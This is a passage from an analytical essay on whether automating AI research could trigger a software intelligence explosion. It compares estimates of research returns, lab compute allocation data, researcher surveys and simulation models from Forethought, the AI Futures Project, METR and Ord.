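Chess has the best data and the lowest central estimate. Chess programs have ratings that researchers can track from year to year, whereas Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for the other fields. But the estimate may not apply to language models, which are very different from chess programs.

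For language models, Ho and Whitfill estimate 1.89 from counts of papers and 0.96 from company inputs. The choice of input measure therefore changes the estimate by about a factor of two and determines which side of the threshold it falls on. Neither measure is good, because a count of papers on language misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connections that Transformers took from computer vision, and company inputs miss academic research. Some of the earlier estimates also imply that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider that unrealistic and hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than λ or β separately.

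None of these studies separates r_exp from r_cog. The estimates for vision and language models use training efficiency and apply the result to AI labor. Ho and Whitfill note that this works only if the effective size of an AI workforce grows in proportion to training compute. Tadepalli combines training and inference measurements into a single rate for labor. Cunningham and colleagues write separate equations for training and inference efficiency, in which progress in each helps the other, but they don't give separate returns for the two.

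The yearly gains do allow a rough comparison. If the same research effort produced both efficiencies, g_R is the same for both and cancels out:

r_exp/r_cog = g_exp/g_cog

If AI labor gets cheaper at the same rate as inference, 3.2-fold a year, the ratio depends on which measure is used for experiments. The last column shows how large r_cog must be for r_exp to exceed 1.

| What represents experiments | r_exp/r_cog | r_cog needed |
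|---|---|---|
| Small training runs, at 1.5-fold a year | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| Training to the level of GPT-2, at 2.5-fold | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Language-model trend, at 2.7-fold | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| Experiments that mostly generate data | 1 | 1 |

These ratios combine measurements from different periods and assume steady growth in both efficiencies, so they could be far off. In the first row, an explosion with complements would require a higher r_cog than any central estimate in the published list. In the other rows, Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models would be high enough, but their estimate of 0.96 would not.

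## What laboratories and their researchers report

Outsiders have to use prices and efficiency trends to infer which research input is scarce. People inside a laboratory can observe this more directly because they know how managers divide the chips and whether researchers spend their time waiting for experiments or writing code. Companies have published some of this information, though rarely in the form required for the models.

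### How laboratories divide their compute

The best-known breakdown of compute spending is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, which is based on press reports of figures OpenAI showed investors. The company reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on serving customers. It also reported $1 billion for research compute, a cost it spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, for a total of $2 billion. Because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion for research and development.

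Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs behind the models OpenAI released over about a year. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values from these ranges give a cost of about $390 million. All the final runs cost about $500 million, or 10 percent of the total, and the other 90 percent went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

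This helps explain why published ratios of experiments to training differ so much. The 1:3 ratio that Whitfill and Wu use matches OpenAI's own labels, with $1 billion for research and $3 billion for training. The 9:1 ratio comes from counting everything except the final runs of released models as experiments. Neither ratio quite fits the models of research effort, since synthetic data can go straight into a final training run without researchers learning anything from it.

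The choice of compute figure affects how much extra labor could achieve. If research compute is $1 billion, experiments account for 59 percent of OpenAI's research effort and labor for 41 percent. If it is $4.5 billion, the shares are 87 and 13 percent.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the estimate for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before selling shares. Final runs took 22.6 percent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, although both had budgets less than a twentieth of OpenAI's. MiniMax's higher percentage might mean that companies behind the frontier can copy what works and run fewer experiments, but Z.ai's lower percentage doesn't fit that explanation. Denain and Wu caution that spending overstates how much computation experiments use, because chips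 are idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

The newest figures, from Anthropic's share-listing documents, are less detailed. They show $8.95 billion of compute spending in the first half of 2026 but do not separate experiments from AI labor. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that at least 66 percent of the spending went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic describes itself as "compute-constrained", meaning that customers want more than it can supply. Its researchers share the same pool of chips and may be short of them too, but the statement doesn't establish that.

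### What a shift toward AI labor reveals

The best evidence on how much compute goes to AI labor comes from OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the share of its compute used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Its AI agents' internal token use grew about 22-fold over the same period, according to *GPT‑5.6* (2026). OpenAI adds that these figures do not measure research progress on their own.

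OpenAI did not publish the share, which must have started at 1 percent or less to grow 100-fold. Later figures suggest that it is still small. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median member of the research organization was using more than $600 of AI labor a day at the prices customers pay, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. If 2,000 people averaged $2,000 a day (both numbers are guesses), the yearly bill would be $1.5 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spend roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the bill would be 3 percent of that.

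A laboratory that moves a chip from experiments to AI labor presumably expects to learn more by using it that way. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, written before coding agents were common, argued that because experiments were the bottleneck, a laboratory should run no AI researchers until their ideas were better than those of its best people. OpenAI's choices contradict this for coding but not for ideas, because high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what its agents produce.

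The shift also doesn't show that labor can replace experiments. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed staff and a fixed number of research chips, and AI can do the same work as the staff. AI starts at a break-even point, just inefficient enough that every chip is better used for experiments. The table shows the best share of chips to use for AI labor as AI becomes more efficient than that. Labor and experiments are assumed to have equal weights and start in equal amounts, and experiments do not become more efficient.

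| AI labor's efficiency relative to break-even | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 times | 16% | 45% | 90% |
| 100 times | 8% | 50% | 99% |
| 10,000 times | 1% | 50% | nearly 100% |

The share rises at first in every column. If labor and experiments are complements, it later falls, because a few chips can supply all the labor that the experiments can use. OpenAI's 100-fold increase therefore shows that AI coding has passed break-even, but σ could still be above or below 1. A share that kept rising for years while AI labor got cheaper would be evidence for substitution.

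OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. If AI agents made this possible, a shortage of labor had been limiting the number of experiments. But OpenAI's available compute also grew substantially, and the count doesn't show whether the experiments became smaller. The company calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

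OpenAI created an accidental test that month when it restricted its new Astra model to more secure systems. The number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent the following week. Researchers moved most of that compute to other models, so the total fell by only about 2 percent. But the figures don't show whether researchers learned as much from the other models, which is what matters for the dispute over near-frontier experiments.

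### What researchers say about more compute

The most direct approach is to ask researchers how much faster they would work with more chips or colleagues. Inference Magazine notes that very few public resources cover automating research at leading laboratories, and relies heavily on one podcast interview. In it, Sholto Douglas, then a researcher on Google's Gemini models, guessed that the program would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute".

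His guess implies that doubling compute makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. Its implications for labor depend on σ. The next table shows the share of compute at which his guess would be correct, if speed is proportional to research effort (λ = 1).

| σ | Compute's share today | Speed with 10 times the researchers | Speed with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
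| 0.71 | 79% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 70% | 2.0 | unlimited |
| 2 | 57% | 3.7 | unlimited |

At every σ in the table, compute contributes more than labor today. But the guess can't determine σ, because it is consistent with both a laboratory that would gain almost nothing from more researchers and one that would gain a great deal. Douglas may have had larger training runs in mind as well as more experiments.

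The eight researchers in the survey that Davidson cites expected a sixfold speed-up if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. If both guesses were right, σ would have to be above 0.71, because at 0.71 even unlimited labor would make progress only 1.8 times as fast. At σ = 1, the improvement in talent would have to equal the effect of having nearly 400 times as many ordinary researchers. Either the guesses are inconsistent, or the best researchers get much more out of each experiment, which would count in the model as a gain in experimental efficiency.

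AI may be starting to contribute some of that judgment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at choosing what to do next in 64 percent of cases in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Better choices could prevent wasted experiments, but the comparison doesn't show how many.

### Code, productivity and progress

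Reports of AI's effect on research speed measure at least three different things, and the reported effect is smaller for measures closer to actual progress.

The largest figures are for code. Cunningham and colleagues report that the lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that AI's share of approved code at the company rose from low single digits to over 80 percent between January 2025 and May 2026. But more lines of code don't necessarily mean more useful research, and AI may write longer programs.

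Self-reported productivity has risen less. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about fourfold in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, but Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high. They also cite an influential study which found that early-2025 tools made engineers less productive, so people's impressions need checking against measured output.

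Overall progress is the hardest to measure. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. OpenAI says that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as its measures of code and agent use.

Scarce experiments could explain why the pace hasn't doubled despite an eightfold rise in code, but the overall gain should be small even if labor and experiments are fairly good substitutes. The table shows how much research effort rises when only labor becomes more productive, with experiments at 59 percent of effort.

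| Gain in labor productivity | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.37 |
| 4 times | 1.44 | 1.77 | 1.99 |
| 8 times | 1.56 | 2.35 | 3.06 |

A true fourfold gain in labor productivity would not quite double effort in any of the columns, and duplicated work would further reduce the effect on speed. The lack of a doubling is therefore evidence against a large gain in labor productivity combined with easy substitution, but it can't show that σ is below 1.

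Other explanations don't involve experiments. People still do the planning, and more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. The change is also recent, since the total running time of agents at OpenAI overtook human working time only in June 2026. By mid-August it had reached 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. New methods may not affect measured capabilities until the company trains its next model.

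AI agents may also run out of good ideas. METR compared the cost of human and AI work on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human labor cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement. The agents found the first improvements more cheaply but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Their budget covered chips for both thinking and experiments, so a shortage of experiments can't easily explain why their progress slowed. However, METR's cost curve for the agents comes from a single run, and NanoGPT experiments are tiny.

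If experiments are the main bottleneck, researchers' finished code should be waiting for chips, and extra chips should speed up their work considerably. They should help much less if the bottleneck is human judgment or the quality of AI's ideas. Laboratories could check which is the case from their own records of waiting times.

### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues try to determine whether AI's current contribution is large enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their condition, in simplified notation, is:

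r × u × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, u is the proportional rise in research effort when a model gains one point on the index, and c is the number of points gained for each unit rise in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. They set r to 1 and estimate c at 6.5 from the historical relationship between training compute and index scores. The condition is then u > 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

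A model that is one point better raises research effort by 15 percent. With r = 1, efficiency eventually also improves by about 15 percent, which is equivalent to one more point. The loop sustains itself if each point brings at least one further point. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, adopting Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

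Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much AI has contributed since coding agents appeared. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. If AI gave no productivity gain then and a fourfold gain now, productivity has grown by an average factor of 4^(1/16), or 9 percent, per point. This is below the threshold, so they infer that the feedback is not yet strong enough.

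The comparison depends heavily on r. The last column below shows how much research productivity would have had to rise over the same 16 points.

| Return to research, r | Gain needed per point | Gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 27% | 70-fold |
| 1 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 1.26 | 12% | 7-fold |
| 1.89 | 8% | 3.7-fold |

The fourfold gain would be just enough with Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, but it describes how productive people feel, not total research effort. If labor accounts for 41 percent of effort and σ is 1, a fourfold gain in labor productivity raises effort by only 3.6 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the effect tends to be smaller on research as a whole than on human tasks.

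Another of their formulas gives an even lower figure. If laboratories minimize costs, u equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by the gain in each AI researcher's value per point. They put that gain at 15 to 30 percent, based on a 2023 study. To reach the threshold, laboratories would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers. If the share is 5 percent, u is at most 1.5 percent. The gap between this and 9 percent could mean that staff overstate their gains, that the 2023 study is out of date, or that laboratories still spend far less on AI labor than they should. The last explanation would fit OpenAI's rapid shift.

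Other assumptions could move the result in either direction. The value of c is based on treating better algorithms as equivalent to more training compute, but the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many algorithms help mainly at large scale. The fourfold figure comes from documentation for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. The 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI's contribution was growing. Cunningham and colleagues expect u to be rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

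Passing the threshold would not guarantee that the acceleration lasts. If labor and experiments are complements, u falls as labor becomes abundant. A similar limit applies if AI can improve only part of the training process. When two necessary steps each take half of the computing and AI nearly eliminates the computing needed for one, overall efficiency at most doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is better at work that a computer can check quickly. For the same reason, AI research could accelerate while AI's usefulness for less well-defined work improves much more slowly.

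### Tests that laboratories could run

The most informative test that Cunningham and colleagues propose is a randomized trial in which a laboratory gives teams different amounts of labor and experimental compute and compares their progress. This would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labor in place of some staff. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled would be cheaper still.

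The three answers would give an estimate of σ without any data on prices. They are written here as a, b and c, each a multiple of today's speed (this c is not the earlier index factor). Under the CES function, a × b equals c when σ is 1. Labor and compute are complements if the product is smaller than c, and substitutes if it is larger. This rule holds for any weights on the two inputs and any value of λ. For example, a manager who answered 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5 would be describing complements, because 1.1 × 1.2 is 1.32, which is less than 1.5.

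The answers provide no evidence about σ if doubling researchers has no effect and doubling compute helps as much as doubling both. In that case, labor may be contributing nothing at the moment, which is possible at any σ.

A more practical difficulty is that doubling is too small a change. The table assumes that the two inputs have equal shares and that doubling both makes progress 1.5 times as fast.

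| σ | Speed with 2 times the labor | Speed with 10 times | Speed with 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.4 | 7.3 |

No manager can reliably tell a gain of 18 percent from one of 25 percent, and managers who compete for chips have a reason to exaggerate how much they need them. The differences would be hard to miss if a team had 100 times the labor, which a laboratory could supply with AI agents but not with people. If progress leveled off after the first tenfold increase, that would point to a σ below 1, provided the agents had enough good ideas to test. The NanoGPT result shows why this condition matters. To find out whether the agents lacked ideas or compute for experiments, the laboratory could give some teams more compute when progress levels off. If those teams speed up again, experiments were the bottleneck.

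Ho and Whitfill also propose randomizing compute budgets among researchers. If halving compute reduced research output a lot and doubling it raised output only a little, with staff held constant, that would suggest compute and labor are complements. A full estimate of σ would require several budget levels or some variation in labor. They admit that experiments can't settle everything, partly because few organizations can afford frontier-scale runs.

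Their other proposals would help researchers interpret an estimate of σ. One is to measure how much software progress comes from better data, and another is to check whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, trials on small models could provide a useful estimate of σ for the whole laboratory. If they don't, labor could replace compute easily in those trials even though the laboratory's progress depends on a few large experiments.

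## Simulations of the acceleration before the slower input binds

A laboratory can make years of progress in months without approaching blow-up. Suppose its software has been doubling in efficiency every three months. AI researchers then make the work eight times as fast, but each doubling takes 10 percent longer than the one before. Efficiency doubles 15 times in the first year instead of four, and progress falls back to its old pace after a little over two years. If a laboratory instead gets no initial speed-up but each doubling takes 1 percent less time than the one before, efficiency becomes infinite after 25 years, though the staff would hardly notice a change in the first year.

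The blow-up condition depends only on how doubling times change. The amount of progress also depends on the initial pace and on how far software can improve, so researchers have to simulate the whole path.

### With computing power held constant

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, starts when a company deploys AI that can fully automate its research. Each human researcher gives way to 30 equally capable AI researchers who think 30 times as fast. The company's computing power stays constant from then on, including the part that runs experiments. With A for software efficiency, the model is the idea production equation with σ = 1:

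dA/dt = A^φ F^λ, where F = E^ε L^(1−ε)

Labor L grows in proportion to A, while E stays fixed, so better software provides more AI researchers but no more experiments. Each doubling of software multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(β − λ(1−ε)). At the central values (λ = 0.6, equal weights and β = 0.25), each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the one before.

Forethought's figure for the return to research already includes labor's share, so it corresponds to (1 − ε)r, and progress accelerates when that figure is above 1. The return falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero when software can't improve further. From a central value of 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach that limit.

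| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return, including labor's share | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| λ(1 − ε) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Without the limit, the median values lead to blow-up after about eleven months, whereas with it they give roughly four years of AI progress in the first year, with the pace already falling by the end of that year. A year of AI progress here means the combined gains from software and growing compute in a recent year. Since Forethought attributes half of those gains to software, four years of AI progress requires eight years' worth of software gains.

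Drawing the four quantities at random from these ranges gives a 57 percent chance of at least three years of progress in one year or less, and an 18 percent chance of at least ten years of progress. The chances of the same progress within four months are 41 and 12 percent. Forethought rounds the one-year figures to 60 and 20 percent and has little confidence in the exact numbers. Thirty years of progress in one year would require either 30 factors of ten in efficiency or a new approach to AI.

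Many of the fast simulations never come close to blow-up. With a return of 0.8, progress slows from the start, but if the initial speed-up is 32 and the other values are at their medians, the first year still brings about three and a half years of progress. With a return of 1.5 and an initial speed-up of 2, progress accelerates, but the first year brings only about 1.4 years of progress.

The estimate of the initial speed-up comes mostly from guesses. Five researchers were asked how much faster AI progress would be with this much extra labor, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. The average was 5, which implies a tenfold speed-up in software if software accounts for half of progress. When asked about each source of speed-up separately, they gave higher numbers, equivalent to a 28-fold speed-up. Forethought chose a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found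 some of the easier improvements.

### How the estimate accounts for experiments

The central return of 1.2 depends heavily on an adjustment for experimental compute. Forethought starts from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. It doubles this figure because more efficient training also allows more capable AI, then raises it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. It lowers the figure to 3 because experimental compute grew in the past but would stop growing in this scenario, and to 1.7 because researchers couldn't look for algorithms that work only on larger hardware. Finally, it lowers the figure to 1.2 to allow for software getting closer to its limits.

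The reduction from 4 to 3 looks small given the model's own equation. With equal weights, and experiments growing as fast as labor, half of the past gains would have come from growth in experiments. The figure should then fall from 4 to 2, and the later adjustments would leave a return of about 0.8. Ho and Whitfill made a threefold cut for the same problem.

Forethought defends the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grew along with research compute, so laboratories couldn't run more of these experiments, and past progress must have come without growth in their number. This supports a higher return, although sceptics use the same premise about experiment size to argue that a bottleneck lies ahead.

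The choice of σ matters at least as much. Forethought's simplest calculation of the speed-up assumes thirty times as many researchers, each thinking thirty times as fast. Because of duplicated work, the extra researchers raise effective labor only 7.7-fold, but the extra speed counts in full, so the total increase is 231-fold. The next table applies this increase at several values of σ, with equal initial weights, λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and no limit on software.

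| σ | Initial speed-up | Return just after the speed-up | Doublings of software in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.71 | 4.3 | 0.24 | 9 |
| 0.87 | 8.7 | 0.72 | 17 |
| 1 | 15 | 1.2 | infinite after about six months |

Software has recently been doubling about four times a year in Forethought's units. The 17 doublings in the first year at σ = 0.87 are therefore more than four years' worth of software progress, although the pace falls from the moment the AI researchers arrive. With the median limit on software, σ = 1 gives about 45 doublings instead of infinitely many. The gap between 17 and 45 is large, but much less dramatic than the gap between a system that slows down and one that blows up.

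Forethought also ran a version of its simulation in which AI improves gradually before it can do all the research. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 percent, presumably because this version assumes higher returns and more room for software to improve.

### When judgment improves as well as coding

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates two kinds of research labor. Coding makes it faster to carry out experiments. "Research taste" is the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The model first simulates the automation of coding, then of research taste, and finally the period in which AI does all the research. Its main equations, in slightly simplified form, are:

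X = [γE^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

dA/dt = A^φ × T × X

X is the rate at which the company completes experiments, L is coding labor and T is research taste. Both inputs have diminishing returns, with E growing as the 0.65 power of experimental compute and L as roughly the square root of the number of coders. The median value of ρ is −0.155, which makes σ about 0.87, so coding and experimental compute are mild complements. Unlimited coding labor could raise the pace of research only to a ceiling, which the forecasters put between 2 and 201 times today's pace.

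Taste has no such ceiling in these equations because T multiplies the whole expression for X, though the full model includes limits to intelligence. If a company learns twice as much from every experiment, its research goes twice as fast, even when it has more coders than it can use. Taste therefore has much the same effect as experimental efficiency.

Suppose each doubling of software raises taste by m doublings. Once coding has stopped helping, X is constant and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(m − β). Growth keeps accelerating if m is above β. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity". At the central values of m = 0.248 and β = 0.315, each doubling of taste takes 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) times as long as the one before, or about 20 percent longer. In 38 percent of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

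This condition doesn't depend on σ, but σ determines how long coding keeps contributing. Suppose coding labor and experimental compute start with equal weight, compute stays fixed, and each doubling of software doubles the number of AI coders. At the central values of m and β, growth then accelerates at first for every σ in this table.

| σ | Improvement in software before the acceleration ends |
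|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 40-fold |
| 0.71 | about 11,000-fold |
| 0.87 | about 30 billion-fold |
| 1 | never ends |

A factor of thirty billion is more than ten orders of magnitude, close to Forethought's central estimate of how far software can improve. When the inputs are such mild complements, the shortage of experiments might hardly matter before software reaches its limits. But these figures assume equal weights, which put the ceiling from coding at about 88 times the starting pace. If the true ceiling is near 2 times that pace, the acceleration would end far sooner.

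The forecasters' full simulations also let the company's computing power grow. In some, AI reaches superintelligence, meaning it is much better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task, within months of full automation of research. In others, progress slows and the company has to wait for more chips. With Eli Lifland's parameters, going from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes less than a year in 26 percent of simulations and less than three years in 43 percent. He raises these to 30 and 60 percent in his own forecast, partly because a company with abundant labor could switch to research that needs less compute, and partly because AI could also improve hardware.

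An earlier model by the same group treated labor as the only input to software progress, and adding experimental compute delayed the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder by about a year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. A further update from the AI Futures Project shortened the timelines slightly more and improved the model and its evidence. These updates make the acceleration start earlier, but an earlier start doesn't by itself make it larger.

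### The time for one round of improvement

In these simulations, each improvement starts to help with the next one almost immediately. Ord proves that a system that improves in separate rounds grows to infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time and their improvements add up without limit.

For blow-up, the time per round therefore has to approach zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. If the first round takes one month, the second half a month, the third a third of a month and so on, the total grows without limit, so there is no blow-up. If the first round takes one month and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take two months. The gain per round matters much less. Even a millionfold gain per round does not produce blow-up unless infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and in that case adding one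 unit of capability per round is enough.

If experiments have a minimum length, a laboratory cannot complete infinitely many successive rounds in a finite time. Suppose that its first round takes 30 days, each round is 10 percent shorter than the last, and each makes software 20 percent more efficient. With no minimum, infinitely many rounds would take place within 300 days. But if the shortest useful experiment takes a week, and each round needs the result of the previous one, then every round after the 14th, which ends on about day 231, takes a week. By the end of the first year, the laboratory has completed 33 rounds, and software is about 400 times as efficient as at the start. From then on, efficiency grows only exponentially, by a factor of about 13,000 a year.

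Unlimited parallel compute would let the laboratory try every promising idea at once, so it might achieve far more in each round. But a seven-day experiment would still take seven days, so there would still be no blow-up.

If the percentage gain per round keeps rising, growth under a fixed minimum can still be faster than exponential. Ord also finds equations that give such growth with no delay at all, and compares them with ones that blow up:

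| dA/dt | How A grows | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| A | exponentially | no |
| A log A | double-exponentially | no |
| A log A × log(log A) | triple-exponentially | no |
| A (log A)² | faster than a double exponential near the end | yes |
| A^1.001 | hyperbolically | yes |

The second row could apply if A is the number of AI researchers and they benefit slightly from one another's work, so that each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A. It could easily stop applying if ideas get at all harder to find. These paths are therefore a narrow exception when improvement is continuous, but they become the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth if rounds have a minimum length.

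An observer can't identify blow-up from rising growth rates alone. If a capability measure's growth rate is 10 percent in the first month and rises by 10 percentage points each month, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It rises more than a thousandfold in a year but doesn't become infinite at any finite date. Ord therefore suggests that regulators might require leading laboratories to report how long their rounds take, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning.

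He expects growth to go through several phases if each round brings a constant percentage gain. It starts out exponential at a human pace, then accelerates while AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster pace, and it levels off as the technology approaches its limits. A laboratory could make most of its progress after the acceleration has ended.

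At Forethought's median values, software doubles about every nine days at the peak. Training rounds can be longer than that, since a 27-day round that makes software eight times as efficient gives the same average. But shorter rounds would make this pace easier to reach, and training a new model now often takes months. Forethought tested this constraint with a version in which training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. The company uses one extra doubling of software to speed up training each time, so if the pace would otherwise double after five doublings of software, it now takes six. This hardly changes the odds, but the version lets training keep getting shorter as long as progress accelerates, so it doesn't test Ord's case of a fixed minimum training time.

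A laboratory with plenty of chips could still have to wait for results. Kokotajlo has said he wants to think more about such limits on speed, since the AI Futures model currently assumes that experimental compute will be the bottleneck.

### How the models represent experiments

A more general constant-compute model makes it easier to see why the simulations differ. Suppose that each doubling of software raises experimental efficiency by a doublings and cognitive efficiency by b doublings. With labor and experiments combined at σ = 1, the growth equation becomes:

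dA/dt = constant × A^(φ + λ[εa + (1 − ε)b])

Growth blows up if the exponent is above 1. With φ = λ = 0.6 and equal weights, a + b has to exceed 1.33. If software doesn't improve experiments (a = 0), b has to exceed 1.33, but if experiments improve one for one with software (a = 1), b only has to exceed 0.33. At any σ below 1, a and b each have to exceed 0.67.

Forethought's simulation has a = 0 and b = 1. It can still blow up without a limit, because its β of 0.25 lowers the required sum to 0.83. Nobody has measured b directly, and we can learn little about it from history, because discoveries in most fields don't make the researchers themselves much more productive.

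METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which took about 15 hours to build and write up, also uses σ = 1 between labor and compute but allows no substitution between research tasks. When AI does a share f of the tasks much faster than people can, labor becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. Labor is therefore 10 times as productive at 90 percent automation and 100 times as productive at 99 percent. If labor and compute have equal weight, research effort rises about threefold in the first case and tenfold in the second. People doing the remaining tasks set the limit in this model, whereas experiments set the limit for coding in the AI Futures model.

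Unlike Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version, none of these growth equations requires experiments to grow with the largest models. That omission matters most for the AI Futures model, in which growing compute relieves the shortage of experiments. If only near-frontier experiments were informative, the extra compute might help much less.

The other large difference is in how the models treat better judgment. Forethought converts every improvement in AI into an equivalent number of parallel workers, while the AI Futures Project considers research taste a more natural unit. In Forethought's central case, the speed of progress is proportional to labor raised to the power 0.3, so doubling the speed takes about ten times as many workers. In the AI Futures model, doubling research taste doubles the speed. Once coding labor has brought research speed above half its ceiling in that model, adding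 coders can't double it again, but improving taste still can.

The result therefore depends on how quickly AI's taste improves, and the evidence for that is indirect. The forecasters estimated the rate from how quickly AI moved through the range of human performance on various other measures. Choosing experiments may be harder to learn than the skills those measures test, because researchers often need more experiments to find out whether a choice was good.
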